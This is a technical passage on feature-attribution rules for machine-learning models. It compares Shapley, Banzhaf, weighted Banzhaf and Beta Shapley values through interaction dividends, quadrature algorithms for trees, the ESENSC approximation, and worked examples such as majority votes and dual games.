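For the Shapley value, q is uniform on [0, 1], so the average of q^(k−1) is ∫₀¹ q^(k−1) dq = 1/k, as found above. Fixing q at 1/2 again gives the Banzhaf share, (1/2)^(k−1), and fixing q at any other number gives the weighted Banzhaf share, q^(k−1).

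The two ends of the interval also correspond to familiar rules. At q = 0, no other feature is ever present, so a feature gets only its own term, v(i) − v(∅), and nothing from any interaction. At q = 1, all the others are always present, and the attribution is v(N) − v(N without i), the amount the output loses when only feature i is removed, which machine learning researchers call leave-one-out. Every member of an interaction receives the whole dividend, because removing any one of them destroys the term. Marichal and colleagues call the two rules the internal and the external value.

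Beta Shapley lies between these extremes. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, designed it for valuing training data, where the players are data points and v is the accuracy of a model trained on them. They found that a point's marginal contribution to a large training set is small and hard to tell from noise. In tests with 200 data points, a tenth of them deliberately mislabelled, bad points stood out clearly when they joined small sets. When they joined sets of more than 150, the confidence bands for good and bad points overlapped in all four datasets. Kwon and Zou therefore wanted a rule that could put more weight on small sets, and they let q follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share per member is

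c_k = [β(β+1)…(β+k−2)] / [(α+β)(α+β+1)…(α+β+k−2)],

with k − 1 factors above and below the line. For α = β = 1 the distribution is uniform and the formula reduces to 1/k.

Kwon and Zou order the beta distribution's parameters the opposite way from statistics textbooks. Their density is proportional to q^(β−1)(1 − q)^(α−1), so the first parameter goes with 1 − q and the second with q. In Beta(4, 1)-Shapley, q therefore has a mean of 1/5, not the 4/5 a statistician would expect. Most other features are absent, so the rule gives little weight to high-order terms. Swapping the parameters gives Beta(1, 4)-Shapley, which has a pair share of 4/5. As the second parameter grows, the rule approaches leave-one-out.

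The table shows the share that each of eight rules gives to each member of an interaction. The fifth rule averages the feature-alone and leave-one-out values, so q is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Share per member, c_k | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alone (q = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beta(4, 1)-Shapley | 1 | 0.200 | 0.067 | 0.014 | 0.0014 | 0.00011 |
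| Banzhaf (q = 0.5) | 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.0020 | 0.0000019 |
| Shapley (q uniform) | 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Average of feature alone and leave-one-out | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Beta(1, 4)-Shapley | 1 | 0.800 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.308 | 0.174 |
| Weighted Banzhaf (q = 0.9) | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.656 | 0.387 | 0.135 |
| Leave-one-out (q = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

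Multiplying each member's share by k gives the fraction of the dividend that all the members receive together. A value below 1 means some of the dividend goes to no feature, and a value above 1 means the rule counts part of it more than once.

| Total for all members, k·c_k | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alone (q = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
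| Beta(4, 1)-Shapley | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.071 | 0.014 | 0.0023 |
| Banzhaf (q = 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.020 | 0.000038 |
| Shapley (q uniform) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of feature alone and leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Beta(1, 4)-Shapley | 1 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Weighted Banzhaf (q = 0.9) | 1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Leave-one-out (q = 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |

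A member's share of a high-order term depends almost entirely on how much of the distribution of q lies close to 1. Beta(4, 1)-Shapley gives members of pairs and triples a far smaller share than Banzhaf does, but at order 20 its share is about 60 times as large, because q is occasionally near 1 under Beta(4, 1)-Shapley and never is under Banzhaf. Half of the Shapley share at order 20 likewise comes from values of q above 0.966, where nearly every feature is present.

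With q fixed at 0.9, the members' total share rises with the order of the interaction, peaks at orders nine and ten, and then falls towards zero. Such a rule overcounts medium-sized interactions and gives very large ones almost no credit.

### Which schedules of shares are possible

An analyst might prefer to choose the shares directly, but only some sequences of shares belong to a semivalue. Shares cannot rise with k, because k particular features are never present together more often than k − 1 of them are. The repeated differences described above must also be non-negative. A sequence with these properties is completely monotonic. *Generating Semivalues via Unanimity Games* (Bernardi and Lucchetti, 2015) proves that the semivalues on all finite games are exactly the rules whose shares form a completely monotonic sequence.

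These conditions exclude some reasonable-looking schedules. Suppose we divide terms up to order three equally, as Shapley does, and ignore all larger ones. The shares would be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and then 0. With four features, the weight on each set of size one would have to be 1/2 − 2/3 + 0 = −1/6. If feature 1's marginal contribution to the set {3} rose and its other marginal contributions stayed the same, feature 1's attribution would fall. An analyst can still drop the high-order terms and divide the rest, but the result isn't a semivalue of the original model.

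If a rule gives the same share at two consecutive orders, it gives that share at all higher orders too. For example, if pairs and triples have the same share, then q and q² have the same mean, so q must always be 0 or 1, and every higher power of q has that mean as well.

Only one schedule of shares is efficient. In the unanimity game of a k-feature set, the attributions add up to k·c_k and the output to be divided is 1, so an efficient rule must have c_k = 1/k for every k. A similar argument proves Kwon and Zou's result that two semivalues are the same if their attributions always have the same sum, because if k·c_k is equal for both at every k, then c_k is too.

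Marichal and colleagues use a different condition to single out the Banzhaf value. They require that when an analyst merges two features, such as the words "New" and "York", the merged feature receives the sum of what the two received before. Merging turns a term of order k that contains both words into one of order k − 1, so the condition is 2c_k = c_(k−1). Since c₁ = 1, the share must halve each time the order rises by one. Under Banzhaf, two members of a triple get 1/4 each before the merger, and the merged feature gets 1/2. Under Shapley, the two get 2/3 together before and 1/2 after, so a change in how a program splits text into words can move credit to the third feature. The third feature's share of the term also rises under Banzhaf, from 1/4 to 1/2.

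### How far rules that halve pairs can differ

The Shapley and Banzhaf values both give each member of a pair half of the pair's dividend. Many other semivalues do too, since the only requirement is that q has a mean of 1/2. Two inequalities limit how much these semivalues can differ on larger terms.

The lower limit comes from Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. For k of at least 3, q^(k−1) is a convex function of q on the interval from 0 to 1, so

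c_k = average of q^(k−1) ≥ (average of q)^(k−1) = 1/2^(k−1).

The function is strictly convex, so equality holds only if q is constant. Therefore, among semivalues that are defined for any number of features and give each member half of every pair term, the Banzhaf value gives a strictly smaller share than any other at every order from three upwards.

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power cannot increase it, so q^(k−1) ≤ q for k ≥ 2, and c_k is at most 1/2. Above order two, c_k equals 1/2 only if q is always 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2. This rule averages the feature-alone and leave-one-out values, and its share stays at 1/2 however many features the term has. At order ten, the possible shares range from 0.002 to 0.5, and the Shapley share is 0.1.

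At order three, these rules give different shares because the variance of q differs. A member's share of a triple is the mean of q², which equals the square of the mean of q plus its variance. The mean is 1/2 under all three rules, so the share is 1/4 plus the variance. The variance is 0 for Banzhaf, 1/12 for Shapley and 1/4 for the average of the two extremes, which gives shares of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2.

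The lower limit holds only if the rule covers every number of features. With exactly three features, averaging the marginal contributions to sets of one other feature also halves every pair term, but it gives members of the triple nothing because both partners are never present together. The shortfall below the limit shrinks as n grows. With 21 features, a rule that uses only sets of ten others halves the pairs and gives each member of a triple 0.237, just below Banzhaf's 0.25.

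More generally, if a semivalue defined for all n gives each member of a pair a fraction m, it gives each member of an order-k interaction a fraction between m^(k−1) and m. The weighted Banzhaf value with q = m gives the lower limit.

### Shapley values from a few weighted Banzhaf values

The moment formula also has a practical use. Write Bᵢ(q) for the weighted Banzhaf value of feature i as a function of q:

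Bᵢ(q) = Σ q^(k−1) · a(T), where the sum runs over all T that contain i.

This is a polynomial in q of degree at most one less than the highest order of any term that contains i. The Shapley value is its average over q from 0 to 1. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard method of numerical integration, computes this average from the polynomial's values at m chosen points, and the result is exact if the degree is at most 2m − 1.

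For feature 2 of the five-feature model, B₂(q) = 2q + 20q³. The polynomial has degree three, so two equally weighted points are enough, q = 0.2113 and q = 0.7887. Its values there are 0.611 and 11.389, and their mean is 6, which equals the Shapley value, 2/2 + 20/4.

Li and colleagues applied this idea to decision trees in the TreeGrad-Shap algorithm. It also computes Beta Shapley values with whole-number parameters, for which the density is a polynomial, so the integrand is still a polynomial. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) extended the approach from single features to Shapley interaction values, which score groups of features, and fixed the number of points at eight.

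The method never lists the dividends. It uses a value function that handles an absent feature by following both branches of every split on that feature, weighted by the fractions of the training examples that went each way. With no features present, a leaf contributes its value times all the fractions on its path, a product r. When feature j becomes present, this contribution is multiplied by a factor m_j. If the input passes all the path's tests on j, the factor cancels the fractions for those tests. If the input fails any of them, the factor is 0. When j is present with probability q, the factor is on average 1 − q + q·m_j, so the leaf adds to Bᵢ(q) the amount

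r · (mᵢ − 1) · Π (1 − q + q·m_j), where the product runs over the other features on the path.

Suppose a leaf has the value 10 and lies behind two splits on different features. Each split sends half the training examples either way, and the input passes both. Then r = 2.5 and both factors are 2. Each feature's polynomial is 2.5(1 + q), whose average is 3.75, so the two features together receive 7.5, the difference between 10 and 2.5. A program can do this for all leaves in one pass through the tree by keeping eight products, one for each value of q.

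A path that tests d different features produces a polynomial of degree at most d − 1, so d/2 points, rounded up, are enough. Eight points are exact, apart from rounding error, for paths with up to 16 different features. Wettenstein and colleagues tested 12 models. In ten of them, no path has more than 16 different features, so the algebra guarantees their accuracy. The claim that eight points are enough in practice rests on the other two, whose longest paths have 18 and 48 different features. For these, they compared their results with those of TreeGrad-Shap, which used 12 and 26 points. Across the nine models that both programs could handle, including these two, no attribution differed by more than 1.86 × 10⁻¹¹. The output format rounds numbers with a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the difference would not be visible in the output.

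Eight points are not enough for every model. For a pure AND over 48 features, the polynomial is q⁴⁷, and the eight-point rule gives each feature 0.0204 instead of 1/48 = 0.0208, an error of about 2 per cent. In trained trees, the factors vary more gradually with q because a leaf usually keeps some of its contribution when a feature is absent.

Averaging over q also avoids a rounding problem. The older TreeSHAP algorithm computes each Shapley value by adding and subtracting very large coefficients that nearly cancel, which magnifies small rounding errors. On the hardest of the 12 models, its attributions no longer summed to the correct total once the trees were more than 32 levels deep, while the eight-point version remained accurate. Another fast algorithm, Linear TreeShap, did worse in tests by Li and colleagues, with errors up to 10¹⁵ times those of TreeGrad-Shap.

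Wettenstein and colleagues also found that the new method ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84. Explaining a 10,000-tree ensemble's predictions for 1,000 clothing images took 5.6 seconds instead of 51.8. For pairwise interactions, the new method was 3.8 to 58 times as fast, although on a graphics processor the older method was faster for three of the 11 models. The largest reported speedup, about 1,200 times, was for interactions of order six in one model, when explaining a single prediction with both programs written in Python.

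XGBoost (2026), a widely used library for boosted decision trees, switched to the method in version 3.3.0. The *shap* package calls XGBoost's own code when it explains such models with this value function, so its users get the new algorithm without changing anything. Better integration can't fix a weakness in the value function that Wettenstein and colleagues point out. The function can give different explanations for two trees that make identical predictions, because the fractions depend on how each tree arranges its splits.

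## Comparing Shapley and Banzhaf attributions of the same model

Adding the shares from the last section gives each feature's attribution in the five-feature model. The model's dividends are a(1) = 3, a(12) = 2 and a(2345) = 20. Shapley and Banzhaf differ only in the share of the 20 they give to each of features 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| Feature | From a(1) and a(12) | From a(2345), Shapley | Shapley value | From a(2345), Banzhaf | Banzhaf value |
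|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 5 | 20 | 25 | 10 | 15 |

The Shapley values add up to v(N) = 25 and the Banzhaf values to 15. The difference of 10 is half of the four-way term. Feature 1 gets 4 under both, but it ranks last under Shapley and first under Banzhaf because the attributions of all the other features fall.

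The reversal depends on the size of the four-way term. Feature 1 ranks first under both rules if the term is below 12, and last under both if it is above 32. It ranks last under Shapley and first under Banzhaf only if the term is between 16 and 24.

The Shapley and Banzhaf values can rank two features in opposite orders only if each feature gives a higher output than the other when added to some set of the remaining features. Features 1 and 3 can be compared on eight such sets. Feature 1 gives the higher output on seven of them, by 3 or 5 points, and feature 3 gives the higher output on one, by 15 points, when features 2, 4 and 5 are present. The Banzhaf value gives each comparison a weight of 1/8, which puts feature 1 ahead by 1.5. The Shapley value gives the comparison with features 2, 4 and 5 present a weight of 1/4, which puts feature 3 ahead by 1. The two values always rank a pair the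 same way if one feature never gives the lower output, as in weighted voting, where a member with more votes is never less useful to a coalition than a member with fewer.

### Where the rules agree and how fast they part

If all dividends are of order one or two, Shapley and Banzhaf give identical attributions for every feature. For a dividend of order k, where k is three or more, each member's Shapley share is 2^(k−1)/k times its Banzhaf share. The ratio is 4/3 at order three, 2 at order four, 3.2 at order five, about 51 at order ten and about 26,000 at order 20.

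The converse fails for individual models because the differences between the two rules on several high-order terms can cancel. Suppose a model has four features and outputs 0 when two or fewer are present, 1 when three are present and 2 when all four are. Each of the four triples has a dividend of 1, and the set of all four features has a dividend of −2. Each feature belongs to three triples, so its Shapley value is 3/3 − 2/4 = 0.5 and its Banzhaf value is 3/4 − 2/8 = 0.5. The rules agree even though the model has only terms of order three and four.

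### When the Banzhaf values add up to too much

The Banzhaf share of a dividend is never larger than the Shapley share. If no dividend is negative, Banzhaf attributions can therefore add up to too little but never too much. When some dividends are positive and others negative, the sum can also be too large.

Consider a majority vote of nine features, which outputs 1 when at least five are present and 0 otherwise. A set of five has a dividend of 1. A set of six contains six such fives but still only outputs 1, so its dividend is 1 − 6 = −5. Continuing in the same way gives 15, −35 and 70 for orders seven, eight and nine. All nine features play the same role, so it is enough to work out one feature's attribution, adding up by order:

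| Order k | Dividend of each set | Sets that contain the feature | Shapley, with share 1/k | Banzhaf, with share 1/2^(k−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 70 | 14.000 | 4.375 |
| 6 | −5 | 56 | −46.667 | −8.750 |
| 7 | 15 | 28 | 60.000 | 6.563 |
| 8 | −35 | 8 | −35.000 | −2.188 |
| 9 | 70 | 1 | 7.778 | 0.273 |
| Sum | | | 0.111 | 0.273 |

In every row, the Banzhaf amount is smaller in magnitude than the Shapley amount. But after positive and negative amounts cancel, the Banzhaf total is about two and a half times the Shapley total. Over all nine features, the Shapley values add up to 1, as they must, and the Banzhaf values add up to 2.46.

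A more direct calculation confirms both numbers. A feature changes the outcome only if exactly four of the other eight are present. Under Banzhaf, a coin toss decides whether each of the others is present, so the probability of exactly four is 70/256, or 0.273. Under Shapley, the number present is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, so the probability is 1/9.

The slope of the model's average output shows whether the Banzhaf sum is too high or too low. Let F(q) be the average output when each feature is present independently with probability q. A dividend of order k contributes q^k times its value to F(q), and k·q^(k−1) times its value to the slope of F. At q = 1/2, the contribution to the slope equals what the k members receive together under Banzhaf, so the Banzhaf values add up to the slope of F at q = 1/2. The correct total, v(N) − v(∅), is F(1) − F(0), which is the average slope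 between 0 and 1. The Banzhaf sum is therefore too high if the output rises faster than average when about half the features are present, and too low if it rises more slowly there.

For the five-feature model, F(q) = 3q + 2q² + 20q⁴. The slope is 15 at q = 1/2 but averages 25, because most of the rise comes when nearly all the features are present. An OR over ten features rises almost entirely near q = 0, so its Banzhaf values add up to only 0.02 instead of 1. A majority vote rises most steeply in the middle, so its Banzhaf values add up to more than 1. The total grows with the number of voters and is about 8 for 101 voters. A classifier that becomes confident once about half of its input is visible would behave similarly.

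### Rescaling the Banzhaf values

Multiplying all the Banzhaf values by the same factor can make them add up to v(N) − v(∅). In the majority vote, this gives each feature 1/9, the same as under Shapley, but only because all the features are interchangeable.

In the five-feature model the factor is 25/15, and the rescaled values are 6.67, 5.83, 4.17, 4.17 and 4.17, which give the correct total. Feature 1 still ranks first, as it did under Banzhaf, because multiplying every value by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Feature 1 also gets too much under any interpretation, since it never adds more than 5 to any set of other features. The 10 missing points came from a term that doesn't involve feature 1, yet rescaling gives it 2.67 of them.

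Rescaling also breaks linearity, because the factor depends on the whole model. Suppose we split the five-feature model into 3x₁ + 2x₁x₂ and 20x₂x₃x₄x₅, and rescale the Banzhaf values of each part separately. The values for the first part need no correction and those for the second must be doubled, so the sums are 4, 6, 5, 5 and 5, which are the Shapley values. Rescaling the undivided model gives 6.67, 5.83, 4.17, 4.17 and 4.17. For an ensemble of trees, the result therefore depends on whether the program rescales before or after adding up the trees. Each prediction also has its own factor, so a feature with the same effect in two predictions can get different rescaled values.

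When the Banzhaf values have different signs, rescaling them to match the total can reverse their signs or be impossible. Take three features with a(1) = −3 and a(123) = 3.8, so that the total is 0.8. The Banzhaf values are −2.05, 0.95 and 0.95, which add up to −0.15. Rescaling them to add up to 0.8 means multiplying each by −5.33. Feature 1 then gets +10.93, even though it lowers the output in every set except the full one. If a(123) were 4, the Banzhaf values would add up to zero while the total would be 1, so no factor would work.

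Multiplying the attributions for a single prediction by a positive factor doesn't change the ranking of its features, so rescaling is unnecessary if only the ranking matters. Whether an attribution needs the right total depends on what it is used for, which the section on choosing a rule covers.

### The distance between the rules over all possible terms

The examples so far were built to make the rules agree or disagree. Measuring how far apart they are in general requires choosing which games to include and how much weight to give each. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (Feys, 2026) gives equal weight to every dividend. It applies both rules to the unanimity game of each non-empty set of players, squares the difference in each player's attribution, and sums the squares over all players and games.

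With four players, sets of one or two players add nothing to the squared distance between the Shapley and Banzhaf values. In each of the four triples, each member gets 1/3 under Shapley and 1/4 under Banzhaf, which adds 3 × (1/12)² per triple, or 1/12 in total. In the set of all four, each member gets 1/4 under Shapley and 1/8 under Banzhaf, which adds 4 × (1/8)² = 1/16. The squared distance is therefore 7/48, or about 0.15. The squared distance from Shapley to equal division, which gives every player v(N)/n, is 4.83, so Banzhaf is very close to Shapley by comparison.

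If each rule is a point, the line from the Shapley value to equal division contains mixtures of the two, which become more egalitarian toward equal division. Feys also reports that, for four players, only 0.99 per cent of the squared distance from the Shapley value to the Banzhaf value lies along this line. This percentage describes the direction of the gap, not its size. Very little of the difference between the two values comes from the Banzhaf value being more egalitarian.

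As the number of players grows, this percentage tends to one half. With many players, most sets contain about half of them, and Banzhaf gives the members of such large sets almost nothing. A rule that gave every player zero would have the same limit. For a set of n/2 players, Shapley gives each member 2/n, so its squared distance from zero is 2/n. Its squared distance from equal division, which gives all n players 1/n each, is half that, and no other point on the line through Shapley and equal division is closer to zero. Feys takes the limit as a sign that Banzhaf remains permanently distinct from mixtures of Shapley and equal division, but it shows little about Banzhaf beyond the fact that its shares vanish at high orders.

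Feys's formulas also show how fast the gap grows. The table compares the squared distance between the two rules with the squared size of the Shapley value, measured in the same way.

| Number of features | Squared distance as a percentage of Shapley's squared size | Percentage of the squared distance that lies towards equal division |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 35 | 30 |
| 20 | 89 | 51 |

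The two rules look almost unrelated at 20 features because 88 per cent of the 1,048,575 dividends have orders between 7 and 13, and only 210 have order one or two. If a trained model has no sizeable terms at orders 7 to 13, the 89 per cent figure is irrelevant to its attributions. The measure also treats each dividend separately, so it does not account for the cancellation between positive and negative terms that made the Banzhaf values of the majority vote too large.

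Feys calls the measure canonical because many other ways of breaking games into components give the same distance. But all of them have to be orthonormal under an inner product that already counts each dividend equally. To measure how far the rules differ on a particular model, one would have to weight each order by that model's dividends.

### A cheap rule that matches Shapley

Comparing Shapley with another rule that agrees with it when there are no high-order terms might provide evidence that trained models have few large ones. Hiraki, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Axiomatic Alternative to SHAP for Feature Attribution*, propose such a rule, ESENSC, as a substitute for exact Shapley values that takes less computation. ESENSC first averages each feature's feature-alone and leave-one-out values, which is the rule from the last section that gives each member half of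 every interaction. It then makes the attributions sum to the total by dividing any shortfall or excess equally among the features for which at least one of the two values is not zero. With 16 features, this takes 34 values of v instead of the 65,536 needed for exact Shapley values.

If no dividend has an order above two, the average in the first step equals the Shapley value. It already adds up to the right total, so nothing is left to spread. Hiraki and colleagues prove that ESENSC and Shapley coincide for all such models. The Banzhaf value is also the same for these models.

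The equal correction causes problems with higher-order interactions. In the five-feature model, the averages are 4, 11, 10, 10 and 10, which add up to 45, or 20 more than the total of 25. Each feature therefore loses 4, leaving 0, 7, 6, 6 and 6. Feature 1 gets nothing, although it adds at least 3 to every set it joins. If the four-way term were 30, feature 1 would get −2. In the majority vote of nine, no feature changes the output when it is the only one present or the only one missing, so all the averages are zero and there is no feature to which the rule could assign the total of 1.

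Hiraki and colleagues compared ESENSC with exact Shapley values on a neural network and an XGBoost model of house prices in California. The data had eight real features, and they added columns of random noise to reach up to 16. The differences were small when averaged over features and predictions and divided by the spread of the model's predictions, and ESENSC was at least comparable in accuracy to the usual approximations of SHAP. This test is weaker evidence than one with 16 real features would be, because the noise columns have no real interactions with other features. They also predicted a credit risk score from 6 to 16 of the 22 features in a dataset of home equity credit lines, adding a random forest to the two types of model. There the rank correlation between ESENSC and Shapley values remained "remarkably close to 1".

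Hiraki and colleagues prove that the error for any feature is at most half the combined magnitude of the dividends of orders 3 to n − 1, provided every feature passes the test for receiving a part of the correction. If these dividends are small, the agreement must therefore be close. But such close agreement does not establish that the models have little above order two, for two reasons.

The dividend of the full set of n features doesn't contribute to the difference between ESENSC and Shapley values, because both methods divide it equally. Suppose a model has five features and a five-way dividend of 1,000. ESENSC first gives each feature 500. The sum is then 1,500 too high, so ESENSC subtracts 300 from each feature, which leaves each with 200, its Shapley value. The Banzhaf value would be 62.5.

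Second, the differences caused by terms of intermediate order can cancel. Compared with Shapley, ESENSC gives the members of a dividend of order k more, by a fraction (k − 2)(n − k)/(2kn) of the dividend, and gives every other feature less, by a fraction (k − 2)/(2n). If a model has many such terms spread evenly over its features, each feature gains about as much from the terms it belongs to as it loses from the rest. With four features and equal dividends for all four triples, the gains and losses are exactly equal. Agreement between ESENSC and Shapley therefore shows that any high-order terms are small, cover all the features or balance one another out, but not which.

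### Rankings on trained models

The most direct evidence on how Banzhaf and Shapley attributions compare comes from Karczmarz, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models*. The only earlier direct comparison they knew of for tree models used a single tree of depth three. They computed both values for tree ensembles trained on four datasets, using the same value function as TreeSHAP. They hypothesized that the two rules would rank the features in the same order.

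The Shapley and Banzhaf rankings were nearly the same. On three of the four datasets, ranking features by their average absolute attribution gave the same order for the 20 most important features under both rules. For individual predictions on three datasets, one swap was enough on average to turn the Shapley order of the first ten features into the Banzhaf order. Karczmarz and colleagues conclude that the two rules give essentially the same explanations for tree models, and they recommend Banzhaf because it is faster to compute and less sensitive to rounding. Some of the swaps may be due to rounding, since different programs for computing Shapley values gave different orders for the first ten features in one ensemble with trees of depth four.

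Part of the agreement on average importance can be explained mathematically. Karczmarz and colleagues prove that Shapley, Banzhaf and any other weighting of marginal contributions that sums to 1 give exactly the same average absolute attributions if the features are binary, all combinations of them are equally likely in the data, and the model is monotone. A model is monotone if switching a given feature from 0 to 1 either never lowers the output or never raises it.

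This is because the sign of a feature's marginal contribution in such a model depends only on whether the feature is 0 or 1 in the input. All its marginal contributions for one prediction therefore have the same sign, so nothing cancels when they are averaged. Over all inputs, the average size of the contribution is half the average effect of switching the feature from 0 to 1, whichever set the feature joins, so the weights make no difference.

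Individual explanations can differ even when Shapley and Banzhaf give the same average importance. In a variant of the majority-vote example, each of the nine features is a vote of 0 or 1, and a random vote replaces each absent one. Over all 512 inputs, the average absolute attribution of each vote is 0.137 under both rules. But when all nine votes are 1, the output rises from 0.5 to 1, and each vote gets 0.056 under Shapley and 0.043 under Banzhaf. The Banzhaf attributions sum to less than the change in output here, whereas they summed to more than the change when absent features counted as 0.

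Without monotonicity, even the averages can rank features differently. Suppose a model adds 0.12 times one binary feature to the parity of five others, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. If all combinations are equally likely and random values replace absent features, knowing only some of the five doesn't help predict their parity. The parity term therefore has a single five-way dividend of +0.5 or −0.5. Each of the five features has an average absolute attribution of 0.1 under Shapley and 0.031 under Banzhaf. The separate feature has 0.06 under both, so it ranks last under Shapley and first under Banzhaf.

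Tree ensembles also limit how much the rules can differ, because the depth of the trees caps the order of the dividends. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom reports tree depths for ensembles trained on four datasets with 28 to 81 features. On three of them, the XGBoost trees were five or six levels deep, so no dividend could have an order above six, where the Shapley share is 5.3 times the Banzhaf share. On the fourth, a dataset on controlling an aircraft's ailerons, the XGBoost trees had an average depth of 1.85. Most of that model's terms must be of order one or two, where the rules agree by definition. LightGBM, a similar program, produced deeper trees, with an average depth between 8 and 13.

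Filom used different datasets from Karczmarz and colleagues, but shallow trees are common in practice and would help explain why one swap was usually enough. A neural network's dividends, however, can involve every feature, so the near-identical rankings of tree ensembles are not evidence that the two rules would also agree on a network with large high-order terms.

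## Checking whether an interaction is really high-order

Dividends are only one exact way of writing a model's output. In the five-feature model they put 20 points in a single term of order four, but other exact ways spread the same 20 points over terms of every order from one to four. To check how much a claim about high-order interactions depends on using dividends, one can swap the input with the baseline, expand the output in parity functions, or compare the linear fits behind the Shapley and Banzhaf values.

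### Swapping the input and the baseline

Suppose a bank's model refuses applicant A and accepts applicant B. The two differ in four features, and the model refuses only people who have all four of A's values. If we explain A's refusal with B as the baseline, the model is an AND, since refusal requires all four of A's values. If we explain B's acceptance with A as the baseline, the model is an OR, since any one of B's values is enough for acceptance. Both explanations use the same 16 masked inputs.

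To do this for the five-feature model, let y = 1 − x for each feature, so that y is 1 when the feature has its baseline value. Then

v = 3(1 − y₁) + 2(1 − y₁)(1 − y₂) + 20(1 − y₂)(1 − y₃)(1 − y₄)(1 − y₅).

Multiplying out the brackets turns the three dividends into a constant of 25 and 17 other terms. The four-way term alone produces 15 non-constant terms: −20 for each of its features, +20 for each pair, −20 for each triple and +20 for all four together. These terms follow the pattern of an OR, with the signs reversed because the output now falls from 25 to 0.

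Game theorists describe the swap with the dual game, v*(S) = v(N) − v(N without S), which is the amount lost when S is removed from the full set. The dividend of a k-feature set T in the dual game is (−1)^(k+1) times the sum of a(R) over all sets R that contain T. Except for the constant, the dual game's dividends are the swapped terms with their signs reversed.

Swapping the input and baseline changes only the sign of the Shapley and Banzhaf values. After the swap, adding feature i to a set S moves the feature from its input value to its baseline value. This changes the output by v(R) − v(R ∪ i), where R contains the other features not in S. The marginal contributions are therefore the same with opposite signs, and the weight for sets of size s now applies to sets of size n − 1 − s. Both rules give these two sizes the same weight per set. For feature 2, the swapped terms give −22 + 1 + 30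 − 20 + 5 = −6 under Shapley and −22 + 1 + 30 − 15 + 2.5 = −3.5 under Banzhaf, compared with 6 and 3.5 before.

A weighted Banzhaf value can give very different shares to the members of an AND and an OR. A member of an AND makes a difference only when the other k − 1 members are all present, which has probability q^(k−1), while a member of an OR makes a difference only when they are all absent, which has probability (1 − q)^(k−1). With q = 0.9, each member of a four-way AND worth 20 gets 14.58, and each member of a four-way OR worth 20 gets 0.02. The four features would therefore look decisive for A's refusal and irrelevant to B's acceptance.

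For a semivalue defined for every number of features, the swap replaces q with 1 − q. Each such semivalue has exactly one distribution of q, so the swap preserves the size of its attributions for every model if and only if q and 1 − q have the same distribution. They do for Shapley, Banzhaf, the average of the feature-alone and leave-one-out values, and Beta Shapley with two equal parameters. Beta(4, 1)-Shapley becomes Beta(1, 4)-Shapley, and the feature-alone value becomes leave-one-out. Marichal and colleagues define their external value of a group S as v*(S), its internal value in the dual game. For a rule defined for only one number of features n, the condition is that sets of size s and n − 1 − s have equal weight.

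Any rule that is unaffected for every n gives each member of a pair half of the pair's dividend, because its distribution of q is symmetric and so has a mean of 1/2. But a rule can give each member half and still be affected. For example, if q is 1 with probability 1/3 and 1/4 with probability 2/3, its mean is also 1/2. Each member of a triple then gets 0.375 whether the triple is an AND or an OR, but each member of a set of four gets 0.344 for an AND and 0.281 for an OR.

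For rules outside the semivalues, researchers sometimes deliberately choose whether to value a set of features by what it predicts alone or, in the dual game, by what is lost when it is removed. Il Idrissi and colleagues give an example in which a set's value is the share of the output's variance that it predicts. The model adds two independent features and ignores a third, which has a correlation of ρ with the first. The third feature alone predicts ρ²/2 of the variance, but its value in the dual game is zero because removing it loses nothing. Its Shapley value is ρ²/4 in both games. A rule that divides the total in proportion to the players' values, applied to the dual game, gives the three features 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

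### Expanding the output in parity functions

SPEX uses a Fourier expansion, which expresses v(S) as a sum of coefficients F(T), each multiplied by T's parity function. This function is +1 if S contains an even number of T's features and −1 if it contains an odd number. A semivalue depends on how v(S) changes when feature i joins S. T's parity function stays the same unless T contains i, in which case its sign flips, a change of −2 times its old value.

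Let each other feature be present with probability q. Each of the other k − 1 features in T multiplies the parity by −1 if present and by +1 if absent, which averages 1 − 2q. The features are independent once q is given, so these averages multiply, and

ψᵢ = −2 Σ F(T) · (average of (1 − 2q)^(k−1)), where the sum runs over all T that contain i and k is the size of T.

The table shows the average for several rules.

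| Average of (1 − 2q)^(k−1) | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/5 |
| Average of feature alone and leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
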